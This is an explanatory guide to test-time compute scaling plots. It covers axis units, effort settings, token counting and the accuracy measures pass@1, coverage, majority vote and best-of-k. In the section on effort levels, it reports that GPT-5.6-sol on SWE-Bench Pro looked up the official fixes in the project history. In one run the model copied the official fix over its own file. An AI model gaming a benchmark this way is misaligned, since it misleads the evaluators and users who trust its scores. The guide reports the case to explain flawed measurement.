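# How to Read Test-Time Compute Scaling Plots for Reasoning Models

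## What a test-time compute plot shows

A test-time compute plot shows how an AI model's score on a set of questions changes with the amount of computation it uses to answer them. The vertical axis shows the score, usually the percentage of questions answered correctly. The horizontal axis shows the computation, which may be measured in tokens, dollars, seconds or number of attempts, and sometimes has no stated unit. The curve normally rises to the right. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced the o1 model, made the format familiar, and developers and outside evaluators now publish such plots regularly.

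### Tokens, training and working

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. A model generates one token at a time, running its network once for each and adding the token to the text so far. A longer answer therefore takes more computation, and token count is the usual proxy for it. The proxy is rough because a large model uses far more computation per token than a small one.

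A reasoning model is a language model trained to reason at length in writing before it answers. According to OpenAI's guide for programmers, this reasoning can take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens per problem. OpenAI charges customers for these tokens but does not show them the text.

Test-time compute, also called inference compute, is the computation a trained model uses while answering. Training compute is what the developer uses beforehand to adjust the model's numerical weights. The two are easy to confuse on a plot, because both can give a rising curve with tokens along the bottom. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) plots accuracy on 456 programming-contest problems against the average length of the model's working, and accuracy rises steadily with length. But each dot is a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved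 at a different stage of training. Dots further right are models that have been trained more and also write more, so a user can't move along the curve by raising one model's token budget.

Working longer can help a model because one pass through the network does a limited amount of calculation, and some problems need more steps than fit into it. When the model writes down an intermediate result, the next pass can use it. OpenAI says o1 also learned during training to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and drop an approach that is failing.

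More test-time compute does not guarantee higher accuracy. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, Balachandran, Chen and colleagues tested nine models on eight benchmarks and found that unusually long output from a given model is sometimes a sign that it is struggling. Hard questions tend to get longer answers and more wrong answers, so a plot of accuracy against answer length within a single benchmark run can slope downward even where extra reasoning helps.

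### Serial and parallel compute

Serial compute lengthens one attempt so that later steps can build on earlier ones. Suppose a model has to multiply 17 by 24. It writes 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, but adds them incorrectly and gets 398. It then spends more tokens calculating the product another way, as 240 + 168 = 408, and goes back and finds the addition error.

Parallel compute goes into several independent attempts. Five short attempts at the same product might return 408, 398, 408, 408 and 418, and a program that takes the most common answer returns 408. If the long attempt used 600 tokens and each short one used 120, the two methods used the same number of tokens.

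Serial and parallel compute can fail in different ways. Serial compute is wasted if the model never notices its error. Parallel compute needs a rule for turning many answers into one score. Some plots take a majority vote, some use a verifier to choose the best of k attempts, and others report coverage, which counts a question as solved if any attempt got it right. Many systems combine both kinds of compute. The largest set-up that Zhang and colleagues tried runs 16 parallel threads, each with up to 16 rounds of writing, checking and revising a program, and uses 7.6 million tokens per problem on average.

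### How a point gets onto the plot

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) describes its procedure in enough detail to follow one point on a plot from start to finish. Most of the team works at the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models.

To produce one point on the plot, researchers choose a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with a way of grading the answers. One example is a set of 100 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge in many fields. They also choose a model and a token budget, the largest number of tokens the model may use on one question before the software stops it. In this example, the budget is 5 million tokens. The model makes five independent attempts at each question, and an attempt scores 1 if any answer it submits is right and 0 otherwise. The height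 of the point is the average of those 500 scores.

Suppose a model attempts four questions five times each and answers them correctly 5, 3, 1 and 0 times. Its pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is correct, is 9 of 20, or 45%. Its coverage over the same twenty attempts is 75%, because three of the four questions have at least one right answer.

Captions also seldom give the details of the scoring rules. An attempt that runs out of tokens usually counts as wrong, so, as *Forget Faster, Think Shorter* (2026) notes, a score at any fixed budget reflects both the length of the reasoning and whether the model finishes. Such details can reverse a result. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had each of five models write three programs per task and then choose one. This procedure scored 8.6 percentage points below a single answer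 when a missing choice counted as a failure, but 3.6 points above it, with the same compute, when the software submitted the first available program instead. Yang and colleagues therefore treat a score as belonging to a whole configuration (the model, the protocol, the tasks, the tools and the budget) rather than to the model alone.

### Three ways to draw the curve

An evaluator can get the remaining points by rerunning the benchmark at each setting, by scoring one long run at successive token counts, or by pooling many attempts. Captions often omit which method the evaluator used.

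When each point comes from a separate run, the evaluator may vary the effort setting, a named level that the provider offers. OpenAI's levels run from "none" to "max", though not every model has them all. A level doesn't fix the number of tokens, since the models use fewer on simple tasks and more on complex ones, so the evaluator has to measure average use afterwards to know where to plot the point. Effort also affects more than the length of the working. According to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, a guide to the company's coding tool, it changes how many files the model reads, how much it verifies and how far it goes before checking in with the user. Other evaluators vary a hard token budget instead. *Forget Faster, Think Shorter* used budgets of 1,024, 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 tokens, and the models answered every question anew at each one.

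Scoring one long run is cheaper. The evaluator sets a single large budget and records the token count at which each attempt first earns its final score. In the notation of McFadyen and colleagues, attempt *i* has final score *s* and first reaches it after κ tokens, so its curve is

S(t) = *s* if t ≥ κ, and 0 if t < κ.

The plotted curve is the average of S(t) over all attempts. If three of four attempts succeed, at 40,000, 200,000 and 900,000 tokens, and the fourth never does, the curve's height is 25% at 100,000 tokens, 50% at 500,000 and 75% at a million.

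A curve made this way cannot fall, because an attempt keeps its credit even if the model later replaces a right answer with a wrong one. McFadyen and colleagues checked how much this matters by scoring only the first or the last submission in runs where the model wasn't told whether it was right. Solve rates dropped on most benchmarks. They dropped most on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, where models reached a correct answer and then abandoned it. Separate runs can show this kind of decline. In the 2026 paper *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, for example, OpenReason-7B did best on average with its reasoning switched off.

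To pool attempts, the evaluator collects a large batch for each question and computes the score that groups of 2, 4, 8 or more would give. For example, *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports majority votes over groups of 2 to 64, using 64 attempts per question from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. Moving right on the plot adds attempts without changing the amount of working in each.

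### Why one model can have several curves

McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones at the same total budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, at 5 million tokens and averaged over six models, the single attempt solved 41.7% of questions, while at least one of the ten solved 60.6%. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, the figures were 62.5% and 65.3%, a gap too small to be reliable with only twelve problems. Three of the newer models did worse on FrontierMath with ten attempts. Ten attempts began to outperform one at a total budget of about 219,000 tokens on Humanity's Last Exam and 9 to 10 million on FrontierMath.

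Even with a single attempt per question, the result can depend on whether the model has information about its budget. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, observes that a curve from one run and a curve from separate runs are comparable only if each run depends on what has already happened, not on expectations about what is coming. A person with a week for a job, for example, plans it differently from a person with a day. METR leaves open how large the effect is in practice.

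There is some evidence that showing a model its remaining budget can appreciably improve its score. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on hard web-search questions and capped how often it could use each of its two tools. At caps of 10, 30 and 100 uses, it scored 10.3%, 10.5% and 12.6%. With a running display of the remaining budget, it scored 12.8% at a cap of 10. The display came with brief advice on spending, so the count alone may not explain the gain. The model also did more under the same cap when it had the display, at a cost of 6.8 cents a question instead of 5.2. Actual spending therefore has to be measured, since a budget only sets a maximum.

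In *L1*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) found a much wider gap with a small model of 1.5 billion parameters. They trained it to keep to a length stated in the prompt, and at 512 and 1,024 tokens it scored 20 to 25 percentage points higher than the original model did with a forced cut-off. The two models had different weights because of the extra training. Still, the forced cut-off gave the steeper curve, with a slope of 0.37 against 0.24, because its scores at small budgets were so low. Part of the rise on a plot can therefore come from a harsh cut-off at small budgets.

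Output limits are enforced in different ways. One method is to stop the output at the limit, but OpenAI warns that this can happen before the model has produced any visible answer. *An Empirical Study of LLM Reasoning Ability Under Strict Output Length Constraint* (2025) warned the model of the limit in the prompt and inserted a "Time's Up!" message shortly before it, leaving room for a conclusion. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a running countdown that Claude models use to pace themselves, with a separate hard cap. A model may still exceed a limit it has been told about, and strong models are not reliably good at tracking one. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five leading models as agents and found a correlation of only about 0.35 between an agent's strength and its awareness of its budget.

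### Two opposite misreadings

One mistake is to attribute gains from extra compute to a better model. OpenAI reported that o1 averaged 74% on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong high-school mathematicians, with one attempt per problem. The same model scored 83% with a majority vote over 64 attempts and 93% when a scoring model re-ranked 1,000. Comparing the 93% with another model's single-attempt score therefore credits o1 itself with the gain from extra attempts and re-ranking.

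A score at a small budget can also understate what a model can do. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model AISI tested could complete one simulated cyberattack, roughly 20 hours' work for a human expert, without a budget of at least 30 million tokens. A test that stopped at 2 million tokens would have recorded no completions and made the task look impossible for these models. If a curve is still rising at its right-hand edge, the last score is only a lower bound on what the model can achieve with more tokens.

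A chart can combine both errors by comparing a new model's score at a large compute budget with an old model's score at a small one. The new model then gets credit for the effect of the extra compute, and the old model looks weaker than it was.

A reader can guard against both by making the following checks in order, since a mistake in an early one spoils those after it.

1. Find out what the horizontal axis counts, and which of the three methods produced the points.
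2. Identify the accuracy on the vertical axis: one attempt, a vote, a verifier's choice or coverage.
3. If the score draws on several attempts, ask whether anyone could pick out the right answer without already having the solution.
4. On a log-x plot, where equal distances along the bottom are equal multiples of compute, work out how many times more compute each further gain takes.
5. Convert the compute into dollars per question.
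6. Compare two models only at a matched budget, with the same tokens, money or time for each.
7. Look at the right-hand end, and decide whether the curve has reached a plateau, has begun to fall, or stops only because the evaluator stopped.
8. Estimate how far the points would move if the evaluator ran the whole test again.

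## Identifying what the horizontal axis measures

The o1 chart that OpenAI published in September 2024 has two panels, one plotting o1's pass@1 on AIME against training compute and the other plotting it against test-time compute. Both horizontal axes are logarithmic, and neither shows units or values.

Such a chart still shows each dot's height as an ordinary percentage and the order of the dots by compute. If a logarithmic axis has tick marks, they bunch together before each power of ten even if they are unnumbered, so a reader can measure how many times more compute one dot took than another and use that to estimate a slope.

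The absolute amounts are unknown outside OpenAI. Readers can't tell whether the rightmost dot stands for ten thousand tokens per problem or ten million, what it cost, or whether a customer could buy that much. OpenAI says it normally tested o1 at "the maximal test-time compute setting" but doesn't say how large that is. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord points out one consequence. A model that simply tried each problem repeatedly, with a checker to pick out any success, would also produce a fairly straight line on such a chart. Ord guesses that o1 does better than that, but finds little evidence for it in the data OpenAI released.

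When labels are missing, readers also supply their own. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter about AI, took the training panel to show "the old pre-training paradigm" and judged the gain in the test-time panel to be similar or even larger. But OpenAI says in its text that the training compute was used for reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises on problems and gets feedback. Comparing the two gains is risky because a tenfold increase in training compute and a tenfold increase in answering compute can have very different costs.

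A later OpenAI chart plots o1 and its successor o3 against training compute, but even specialists have had to infer what that compute includes. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* bases its inference on one dot, the earliest version of o1 on the chart, which had about 10,000 times less compute than o3 but still scored around 25% on AIME. A model with so little total training compute would be unlikely to score that high, so the axis most likely counts only reasoning training. Epoch AI says it does not know how OpenAI measures that compute.

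The test-time chart in *s1* (2025) avoids these problems by labeling its horizontal axis as average thinking tokens. Its rightmost AIME point is at 7,320 tokens and 57% accuracy. A reader can compare that token count with another model's or multiply it by a price per token to estimate the cost.

### Drawing a numbered curve from outside

Anyone with access to a model's public interface can draw a test-time curve with numbers on the horizontal axis. If the interface offers no direct control over the length of the reasoning, an evaluator can prompt the model to reason for a certain number of tokens and plot the score against the number it actually used.

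When a model will not reason for longer in a single attempt, the evaluator can extend the curve by taking majority votes over repeated attempts. Compute then increases through longer reasoning in the first part of the curve and through more votes in the rest. Readers cannot infer from such a curve what OpenAI plotted for o1, because OpenAI's post does not explain how the company varied the compute.

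### Output tokens and all tokens

Most research papers count tokens, usually the output tokens that the model generates. Token counts are hard to compare across model families because each family has its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) gives the example of "antidisestablishmentarianism", which takes four tokens in one model and nine in another. The differences are smaller over longer texts, at least in English. *Token-as-a-Utility* (2026) found that token counts for identical text varied across tokenizers by a factor of 1.22 for English, 1.09 to 1.21 for programming languages, and more than 5 for Tamil and Khmer. A factor of 1.22 is barely visible on a log-x plot covering a thousandfold range, but on a benchmark of Tamil questions the tokenizer could account for most of the distance between two curves.

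Omitting hidden reasoning can cause a much larger error. OpenAI reports the number of reasoning tokens with each response, so an evaluator can include them, but anyone who counts only the visible text will miss nearly all the tokens. *The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) describes two AIME questions that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 answered at low effort. Anthropic billed 755 output tokens for one and 1,627 for the other, although each visible reply was only a short final answer. An "output tokens" label should therefore specify whether the count includes reasoning.

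A count of output tokens also leaves out what the model reads. This matters little for a single mathematics question, but a great deal for an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps with tools such as a command line. Each step is a new call in which the model rereads the whole history. If an agent begins with 5,000 tokens of instructions, and each step adds 1,000 tokens of its own writing and 1,000 of tool output, then after ten steps it has written 10,000 tokens and read 140,000. After twenty steps it has written 20,000 and read 480,000, so its output has doubled while the total has grown from 150,000 to 500,000.

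*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on the software-engineering tasks in SWE-Bench Pro that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol solved at every effort setting. Between "low" and "xhigh" (extra high), the average run grew from 14.7 to 28.4 calls. Input cost per task rose from $0.17 to $0.60, and total cost rose from $0.27 to $1.24. On DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, input made up 69% to 91% of the cost for each of five models, and reasoning made up at most 15%.

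Adding input and output tokens together can overstate computation. Providers can store and reuse text they have already processed, which is called caching, and a cached token needs far less computation than a new one. A single total counts both equally, so a useful label separates new input, cached input and output.

### Attempts, seconds, operations and dollars

The number of attempts is a reliable measure of compute only within narrow limits. *Test-Time Scaling for Scientific Equation Discovery* (2026) shows that computation grows in proportion to the number of attempts for one model on one task, when the attempts are of similar length. This proportion does not hold across models. A model that makes 64 attempts of 500 tokens each generates 32,000 tokens, while one that makes 4 attempts of 20,000 tokens each generates 80,000. On an axis of attempts, the second model appears to use one-sixteenth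 as much compute, although it generates 2.5 times as many tokens.

Wall-clock time, the time a user waits for the result, can reverse the ranking of two methods. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (2025) compared serial and parallel compute by both tokens and wall-clock time. Serial compute used tokens more efficiently but took 1.6 times as long to reach comparable accuracy. For every token, a chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory, which takes longer than the calculation itself. Attempts run in parallel can share each fetch, so a few extra ones add accuracy with almost no delay. A chart with seconds on the horizontal axis therefore shows little of the compute those attempts add, though the customer still pays for their tokens.

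Time also depends on how many other requests the machine is handling. *Token-as-a-Utility* calculated that, for one model on one card, the relative cost of an output token falls by a factor of 22.5 as the load rises from 1 request to 70. Speed also changes with engineering choices, such as splitting a model across several chips. Zhao, Lv and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are We Scaling the Right Thing?* that evaluators should plot delay and cost per token, because the method that needs the least computation isn't always the best one to run. An average time can also obscure large differences between questions. In Moon's timings of Claude Fable 5 on 20 AIME questions, the median answer took 17.8 seconds and the slowest took 482.9.

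Floating-point operations, the individual additions and multiplications, come closest to what "compute" literally means. A common approximation is

operations ≈ 2 × parameters × (input tokens + output tokens),

where the parameters are the model's numerical weights. By this formula, a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 160 trillion operations to process 10,000 tokens, and one with 400 billion needs fifty times as many. An axis in tokens would put the two at the same place. Outsiders can rarely make the calculation for commercial models, because most developers don't publish the number of parameters. According to *Kinetics* (2025), studies based on operations also largely overlook memory access, which is a critical bottleneck when models answer.

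A dollar axis combines model size, input tokens and output tokens in one number, but that number depends on prices at a particular date and omits the user's time. Sun and colleagues estimated that, for GPT-5.6-sol at extra-high effort, valuing this time at the average US wage of $33.54 an hour raised the cost of a solved SWE-Bench Pro task from $1.24 to $4.62. They assumed that the user does nothing else while waiting, so $4.62 is better read as an upper estimate.

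### Effort settings are names

Many recent charts have the effort settings "low", "medium" and "high" along the horizontal axis. Anthropic's documentation page *Effort* describes the setting as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". The settings are in order, but the spacing between them is arbitrary, so the slope between two points can't be interpreted without measuring how much compute each setting used.

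The names of effort levels do not mean the same thing across providers. *Exstill* (Wei et al., 2026) reports that the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 offer low, high and max, with max as the default. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models default to medium. Providers also use different techniques to control effort. According to Sun and colleagues, OpenAI trained its open model gpt-oss to follow effort words in its instructions, Qwen3's reasoning is cut short at a token limit, and Kimi K3's training penalised runs that exceeded a token budget for the problem.

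The name of an effort level also doesn't mean the same thing from one model version to the next. Anthropic warns that a given level on Claude Sonnet 5.5 doesn't produce the same amount of thinking as on Sonnet 5. Default levels change too. Claude Opus 5 defaults to high and Opus 5.5 to medium, so a tester who compares them without changing the setting unknowingly runs the newer model at lower effort. OpenAI's defaults have also changed. Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*, a reference page for programmers, lists medium as the default for models before GPT-5.1 and "none" for GPT-5.1.

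Some evaluators run every model at its provider's top effort setting, which does not give the models equal budgets. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) had to make an exception for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, because at high effort the model used 30,000 to 61,000 tokens reasoning on a single call and ran out of tokens before finishing its answer. A larger allowance only led to longer reasoning. At medium effort, it beat both rival models running at high effort. The programmer Simon Willison saw something similar when he asked Claude Fable 5.2 to draw a pelican on a bicycle. Extra-high effort produced the best picture, while at max effort the model used 128,000 tokens on thinking and returned no picture.

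Cost varies between calls even for one model at one effort setting, so a point labeled "high" can average calls with very different costs. Moon ran Claude Sonnet 5 five times on each of 30 AIME questions with effort set to high, and again with the setting left out, which also means high according to Anthropic's documentation. Calls cost an average of 8.0 cents with the explicit setting and 7.0 cents without it, and Moon detected no difference in accuracy. The explicit requests always went first, so brief changes in the service could explain the difference in cost. On one question at explicit high effort, the cost of a call ranged from less than a tenth of a cent, for a wrong answer, to 39 cents, for a correct one.

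### What changes when effort rises

Sun and colleagues ran the broadest test of these settings, varying the effort for eight models on four benchmarks while keeping the tasks and prompts the same. Two benchmarks, AIME 2026 and GPQA Diamond (a set of graduate-level science questions), consist of single questions. The other two, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, give agents long software and command-line tasks.

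On single questions, accuracy mostly rose with reasoning effort. GPT-5.6-luna, a small OpenAI model, scored 25.3% on AIME with no reasoning, 75.7% at low effort and 96.7% at extra high. Results on agent tasks were less regular. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6-sol solved 76 of 89 tasks at high effort but 73 at extra high, where it solved five new tasks and failed eight that it had solved at high. All eight models failed at least one task at their highest setting that they had solved at their lowest, and one, Inkling, did best with reasoning switched off.

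Sun and colleagues caution that some of these losses are noise, because each agent attempted each task only once per setting. If each of GPT-5.6-sol's 13 changed tasks were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as eight to five would turn up more than half the time. The team also analysed DeepSWE, where each model had four runs per task, and counted a task as lost only if all four runs at the higher setting failed. Claude Sonnet 5 still went from 90 of 113 tasks solved at the high setting to 85 at extra high. But the losses occurred about as often as chance would produce, so the data do not establish that extra effort makes a model worse at particular tasks. They do show that a customer who pays for a higher setting can't count on it to solve every task the lower one solved.

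The evidence on cost is firmer. Sun and colleagues compared spending on tasks that a model solved at every effort setting, so extra effort could not improve the results. The highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. The setting without reasoning, "none", was not always the cheapest. On such tasks, GPT-5.6-luna made 21.5 calls at "none" and 5.4 at "low", and "none" cost 4.58 times as much. On an axis in dollars, the model's point for "none" would be to the right of its point for "low".

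Higher effort can also change how a model solves a task, and on SWE-Bench Pro this changed what the score measured. The tasks come from real software projects, and the test environment contained each project's history, which could include the official fix. GPT-5.6-sol read that fix on 7 of the 44 sampled tasks (15.9%) at low effort and on 33 (75.0%) at extra high. In one extra-high run, it wrote its own fix, then found the official one, copied it over its own file and confirmed that the two matched exactly. With reasoning switched off, it had solved the same task from the description and the code, at about a fifth of the cost.

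Sun and colleagues then removed the history, blocked most internet access and ran the tasks again. GPT-5.6-sol solved these shares:

| Environment | none | low | medium | high | xhigh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.9% | 61.4% | 72.7% | 72.7% | 77.3% |
| History removed | 43.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% | 61.4% | 59.1% |

Going from low to extra-high effort appears to add 16 percentage points in the original environment, but it adds nothing once the history is removed. Someone who saw only the first row would take it for a test-time compute curve, when much of the rise may come from looking up answers. With 44 tasks and one run each, the exact figures are imprecise, but all eight models scored 11 to 30 points lower in the corrected environment at their top setting. Higher effort can still help in that environment, where DeepSeek V4 Flash rose from 54.5% at low to 72.7% at max. The scoring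 also penalizes high effort somewhat, because a run that costs more than $5 counts as a failure even if its repair is right.

*Bench the Weights* (Faro, Lopardo and colleagues, November 2026) found no consistent effect of effort setting on scores. The team gave agents neural networks with two or three planted faults and scored how much of the lost performance each agent restored in 25 minutes. They tried seven models at several effort settings on nine of the problems, twice each. Claude Sonnet 5.5 improved from 12% at low to 24% at extra high. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 49% at low, 35% at medium and 50% at extra high. Gemini 4 Neon scored 37% at medium and 25% at extra high. When the team extended that comparison to all 42 problems, it scored 37% at medium and 28% at extra high.

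The fixed clock may explain part of this, since longer reasoning leaves less time for experiments. Neon ran the faulty network a median of 21 times at medium effort and 14 at extra high. When Faro and colleagues kept the effort at extra high and raised the limit to two hours, Neon's score rose from 25% to 83%, GPT-6.2 Sol's from 50% to 65% and Claude Opus 5.5's from 27% to 58%. The longer runs also allowed more passes through the network, but the agents typically used only a small part of that allowance. Neon's scores on these problems peak at medium and then fall when plotted against effort, but rise steeply when plotted against minutes.

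## Identifying which accuracy the vertical axis reports

A vertical axis labeled "accuracy" can show any of four measures: pass@1, majority vote, best-of-n or coverage. These can differ widely even for the same model on the same questions. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) tested Codex-S, an OpenAI model, on 164 short programming problems. With one attempt per problem, the model solved 37.7% (pass@1). With 100 attempts, it solved 44.5% when a program picked the attempt whose tokens the model had rated most probable on average (best-of-100), and 77.5% when any passing attempt counted (coverage).

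### Definitions

Let *p* be the chance that one attempt at a particular question is correct. This chance varies from question to question, and all four measures are averages over the questions.

Pass@1 is the average of *p*. An evaluator may estimate it from 64 attempts per question, which makes the estimate steadier but doesn't raise it.

Coverage at *k* attempts is the average over questions of

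1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*,

because (1 − *p*)^*k* is the chance that *k* independent attempts all fail. Its usual label is pass@k. As Chen and colleagues point out, it is also the score of an oracle that picks the best of *k* attempts and already has the tests.

The majority-vote score is the share of questions on which the most common final answer among *k* attempts is right. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced the method for language models, so some plots label it "self-consistency". The winning answer usually needs more votes than any other answer, but not more than half. In *Compute Aligned Training*, Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026) give the example of a right answer with a probability of 0.35, which will probably win if its strongest rival has a probability of 0.1. The score therefore depends on how the wrong answers are spread as well as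 on *p*.

In best-of-k, a verifier scores every attempt and the system returns the one with the highest score. Suppose that a single attempt produces a certain answer with chance *q*, and an answer that the verifier scores lower with chance *L*. The chance that best-of-k returns that answer is then

(*L* + *q*)^*k* − *L*^*k*.

If the verifier ranks the right answer above every wrong one, then *q* = *p* and *L* = 1 − *p*, and the formula becomes the one for coverage. Best-of-k accuracy cannot exceed coverage, and it is lower when the verifier is imperfect.

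### A worked example

Suppose a benchmark has three questions, and the model's chances of answering them correctly in one attempt are 60%, 20% and 1%. Pass@1 is the average of these chances, 27%.

With 100 attempts, the model is almost certain to answer each of the first two questions correctly at least once. On the third, the chance is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. Coverage is the average of 100%, 100% and 63%, which is about 88%.

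Now suppose that the most common answer to the second and third questions is wrong. With enough attempts, the vote will almost always be right on the first question and wrong on the other two, so its score approaches 33%. Between one attempt and many, the score depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. The values below assume that the model's wrong answers to a given question are all the same, and they use odd numbers of attempts to avoid ties.

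| Attempts | Coverage | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 27% |
| 5 | 57% | 25% |
| 25 | 74% | 28% |
| 101 | 88% | 33% |
| 1,001 | 100% | 33% |

The vote does slightly worse with five attempts than with one. Five attempts raise the chance of a correct result from 60% to 68% on the first question but lower it from 20% to 6% on the second, because the model is unlikely to get three out of five right there.

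The spread of difficulty in this example is realistic. Chen and colleagues illustrate their benchmark with three problems that Codex solved with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005.

Because difficulty varies across questions, readers can't calculate coverage from a published pass@1. Using 27% in the formula for every question gives 96% coverage at 10 attempts, but the true figure for these three questions is 66%. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that this shortcut overestimates coverage for two or more attempts unless every question is equally hard.

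### Estimating coverage from a pool of attempts

The obvious way to measure coverage at *k* attempts is to run *k* attempts on each question and check whether any is right, but the result then depends heavily on luck. Chen and colleagues generate a larger pool of *n* attempts, count the *c* correct ones, and calculate for each question

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts that contain no correct one.

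For example, if 3 of 10 attempts are correct and *k* is 5, there are 252 possible groups, and 21 of them contain no correct attempt. The estimate is 1 − 21/252, or 92%.

Putting the observed success rate of 3/10 into the earlier formula instead gives 1 − 0.7^5, or 83%. Chen and colleagues show that this simpler estimate is biased. The bias is downward and shrinks as the pool grows. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains the unbiased formula with a pool of 200 attempts, 50 of them correct, but the coverage it gives at 10 attempts, about 0.94, is the result of the simpler formula. The unbiased formula gives 0.95.

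One pool can supply the whole curve, since the formula works for every *k* up to *n*. Chen and colleagues used 200 attempts per problem to plot *k* up to 100. But a single pool has a single sampling temperature, the setting that controls how much a model's answers vary. For one of the smaller Codex models, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for coverage at 100 attempts. A coverage curve drawn entirely at 0.8 would start below that model's best pass@1 score, so its rise would overstate the gain over that score.

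### Why coverage rises after the vote has stopped

Bay and Yearick explain the difference with what they call the modal ceiling, after the mode, the most common value in a set. As attempts accumulate, the share that give each answer settles at the model's underlying probability of giving it, so the vote settles on the model's most likely answer. Further attempts only make that result more certain, whether it is right or wrong. The score levels off at the share of questions whose most common answer is correct, which is one in three in the worked example.

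Coverage has no such limit because a question counts as solved if even one attempt is correct. It keeps rising towards the share of questions that the model has any chance of answering correctly. If the most common answer to a question is wrong but the model occasionally gets it right, coverage on that question tends to 100% while the vote's accuracy tends to zero.

Bay and Yearick measured both coverage and voting accuracy on a public set of answers from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that attempted each of 500 competition mathematics problems 256 times. A single attempt was right about 27% of the time, while coverage reached 88%. Voting raised accuracy to 45% by about 64 attempts, and more attempts changed it little. For more than four problems in ten, the model had produced a right answer that the vote didn't return.

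The same data show how much the definition of the vote matters. The model answered only 20% of the problems correctly in more than half of its attempts. More than half of the problems the vote got right were ones the model usually got wrong, with its errors scattered over many answers. If the vote required a strict majority, the curve would therefore level off at 20% rather than 45%.

Ousherovitch and Tewari found a similar contrast when they trained Mistral-7B, another open model, on the MATH benchmark. Between 1 and 64 attempts, coverage rose from 15.8% to 59.8%, while the majority vote rose only from 21.9% to 23.9%. The starting points differ because the two measures come from different versions of the model, one trained on answers alone and the other on answers with worked solutions.

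The ceiling is specific to one model, prompt, and set of sampling settings, because changing any of these can change which answer is most common. Bay and Yearick suggest that more varied prompts or a mixture of models might raise it, but they haven't yet tested this. They also warn that extra attempts can make the returned answer worse. They prove this for individual questions, but in the two benchmark-wide voting curves they report, the score flattened rather than fell.

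### Large Language Monkeys

The plots of coverage over thousands of attempts go back to Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*. The title refers to the theorem that a monkey hitting typewriter keys at random for ever would eventually type any given text. The team used five benchmarks:

- GSM8K, grade-school mathematics problems in words (128 problems)
- MATH, harder problems of the same kind (128 problems)
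- MiniF2F-MATH, mathematics problems for which the model must write a proof that a computer can check (130 problems)
- CodeContests, programming-contest problems
- SWE-bench Lite, real faults and requests from software projects

Two Llama 3 models made 10,000 attempts at every problem in the first four benchmarks. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct made 250 attempts at every problem in SWE-bench Lite, where each attempt is a long exchange with software tools.

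Coverage rose on all five tasks. On SWE-bench Lite it went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, while the best published system at the time solved 43% in a single attempt. Much weaker models also gained. Pythia-160M went from 0.27% on MATH to 57% with 10,000 attempts. But none of the Pythia models solved any CodeContests problem in 10,000 attempts.

GSM8K and MATH had no automatic checker, so Brown and colleagues tried three ways of choosing an answer: a majority vote, the attempt that a scoring model rated highest, and a vote weighted by those ratings. For the smaller Llama model on MATH, coverage rose from 82.9% at 100 attempts to 98.44% at 10,000, while the method that improved most over that range rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%.

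The plateau doesn't begin at an exact number of attempts. Brown and colleagues put it beyond several hundred in their abstract but at around 100 in their results. Bay and Yearick say a few dozen are enough to reach it.

High coverage may also reflect lucky guessing. On questions with four options, such as those in GPQA Diamond, random guesses reach 94% coverage after ten attempts. Brown and colleagues checked for this on GSM8K, where answers are numbers and guessing is harder. They read the working behind 105 correct answers from the smaller Llama model and found valid reasoning in more than 90%. There is less evidence for the hardest problems, which matter most at large *k*. For problems that the model got right in at most 10% of attempts, they read 15 answers and found valid reasoning in 11. Three of the other four were answers to a problem whose official solution was wrong, so the model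 got credit for matching an error.

Later work has mostly explained these curves. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), trace the shape of the coverage curve to the benchmark's mixture of easy and very hard problems. They also used this finding to forecast the curve with 100 to 10,000 times less compute. Bay and Yearick reanalysed the original answers and added the missing explanation of the vote. For the smaller Llama model on GSM8K, they found that coverage reached 100% while the vote levelled off at 87%.

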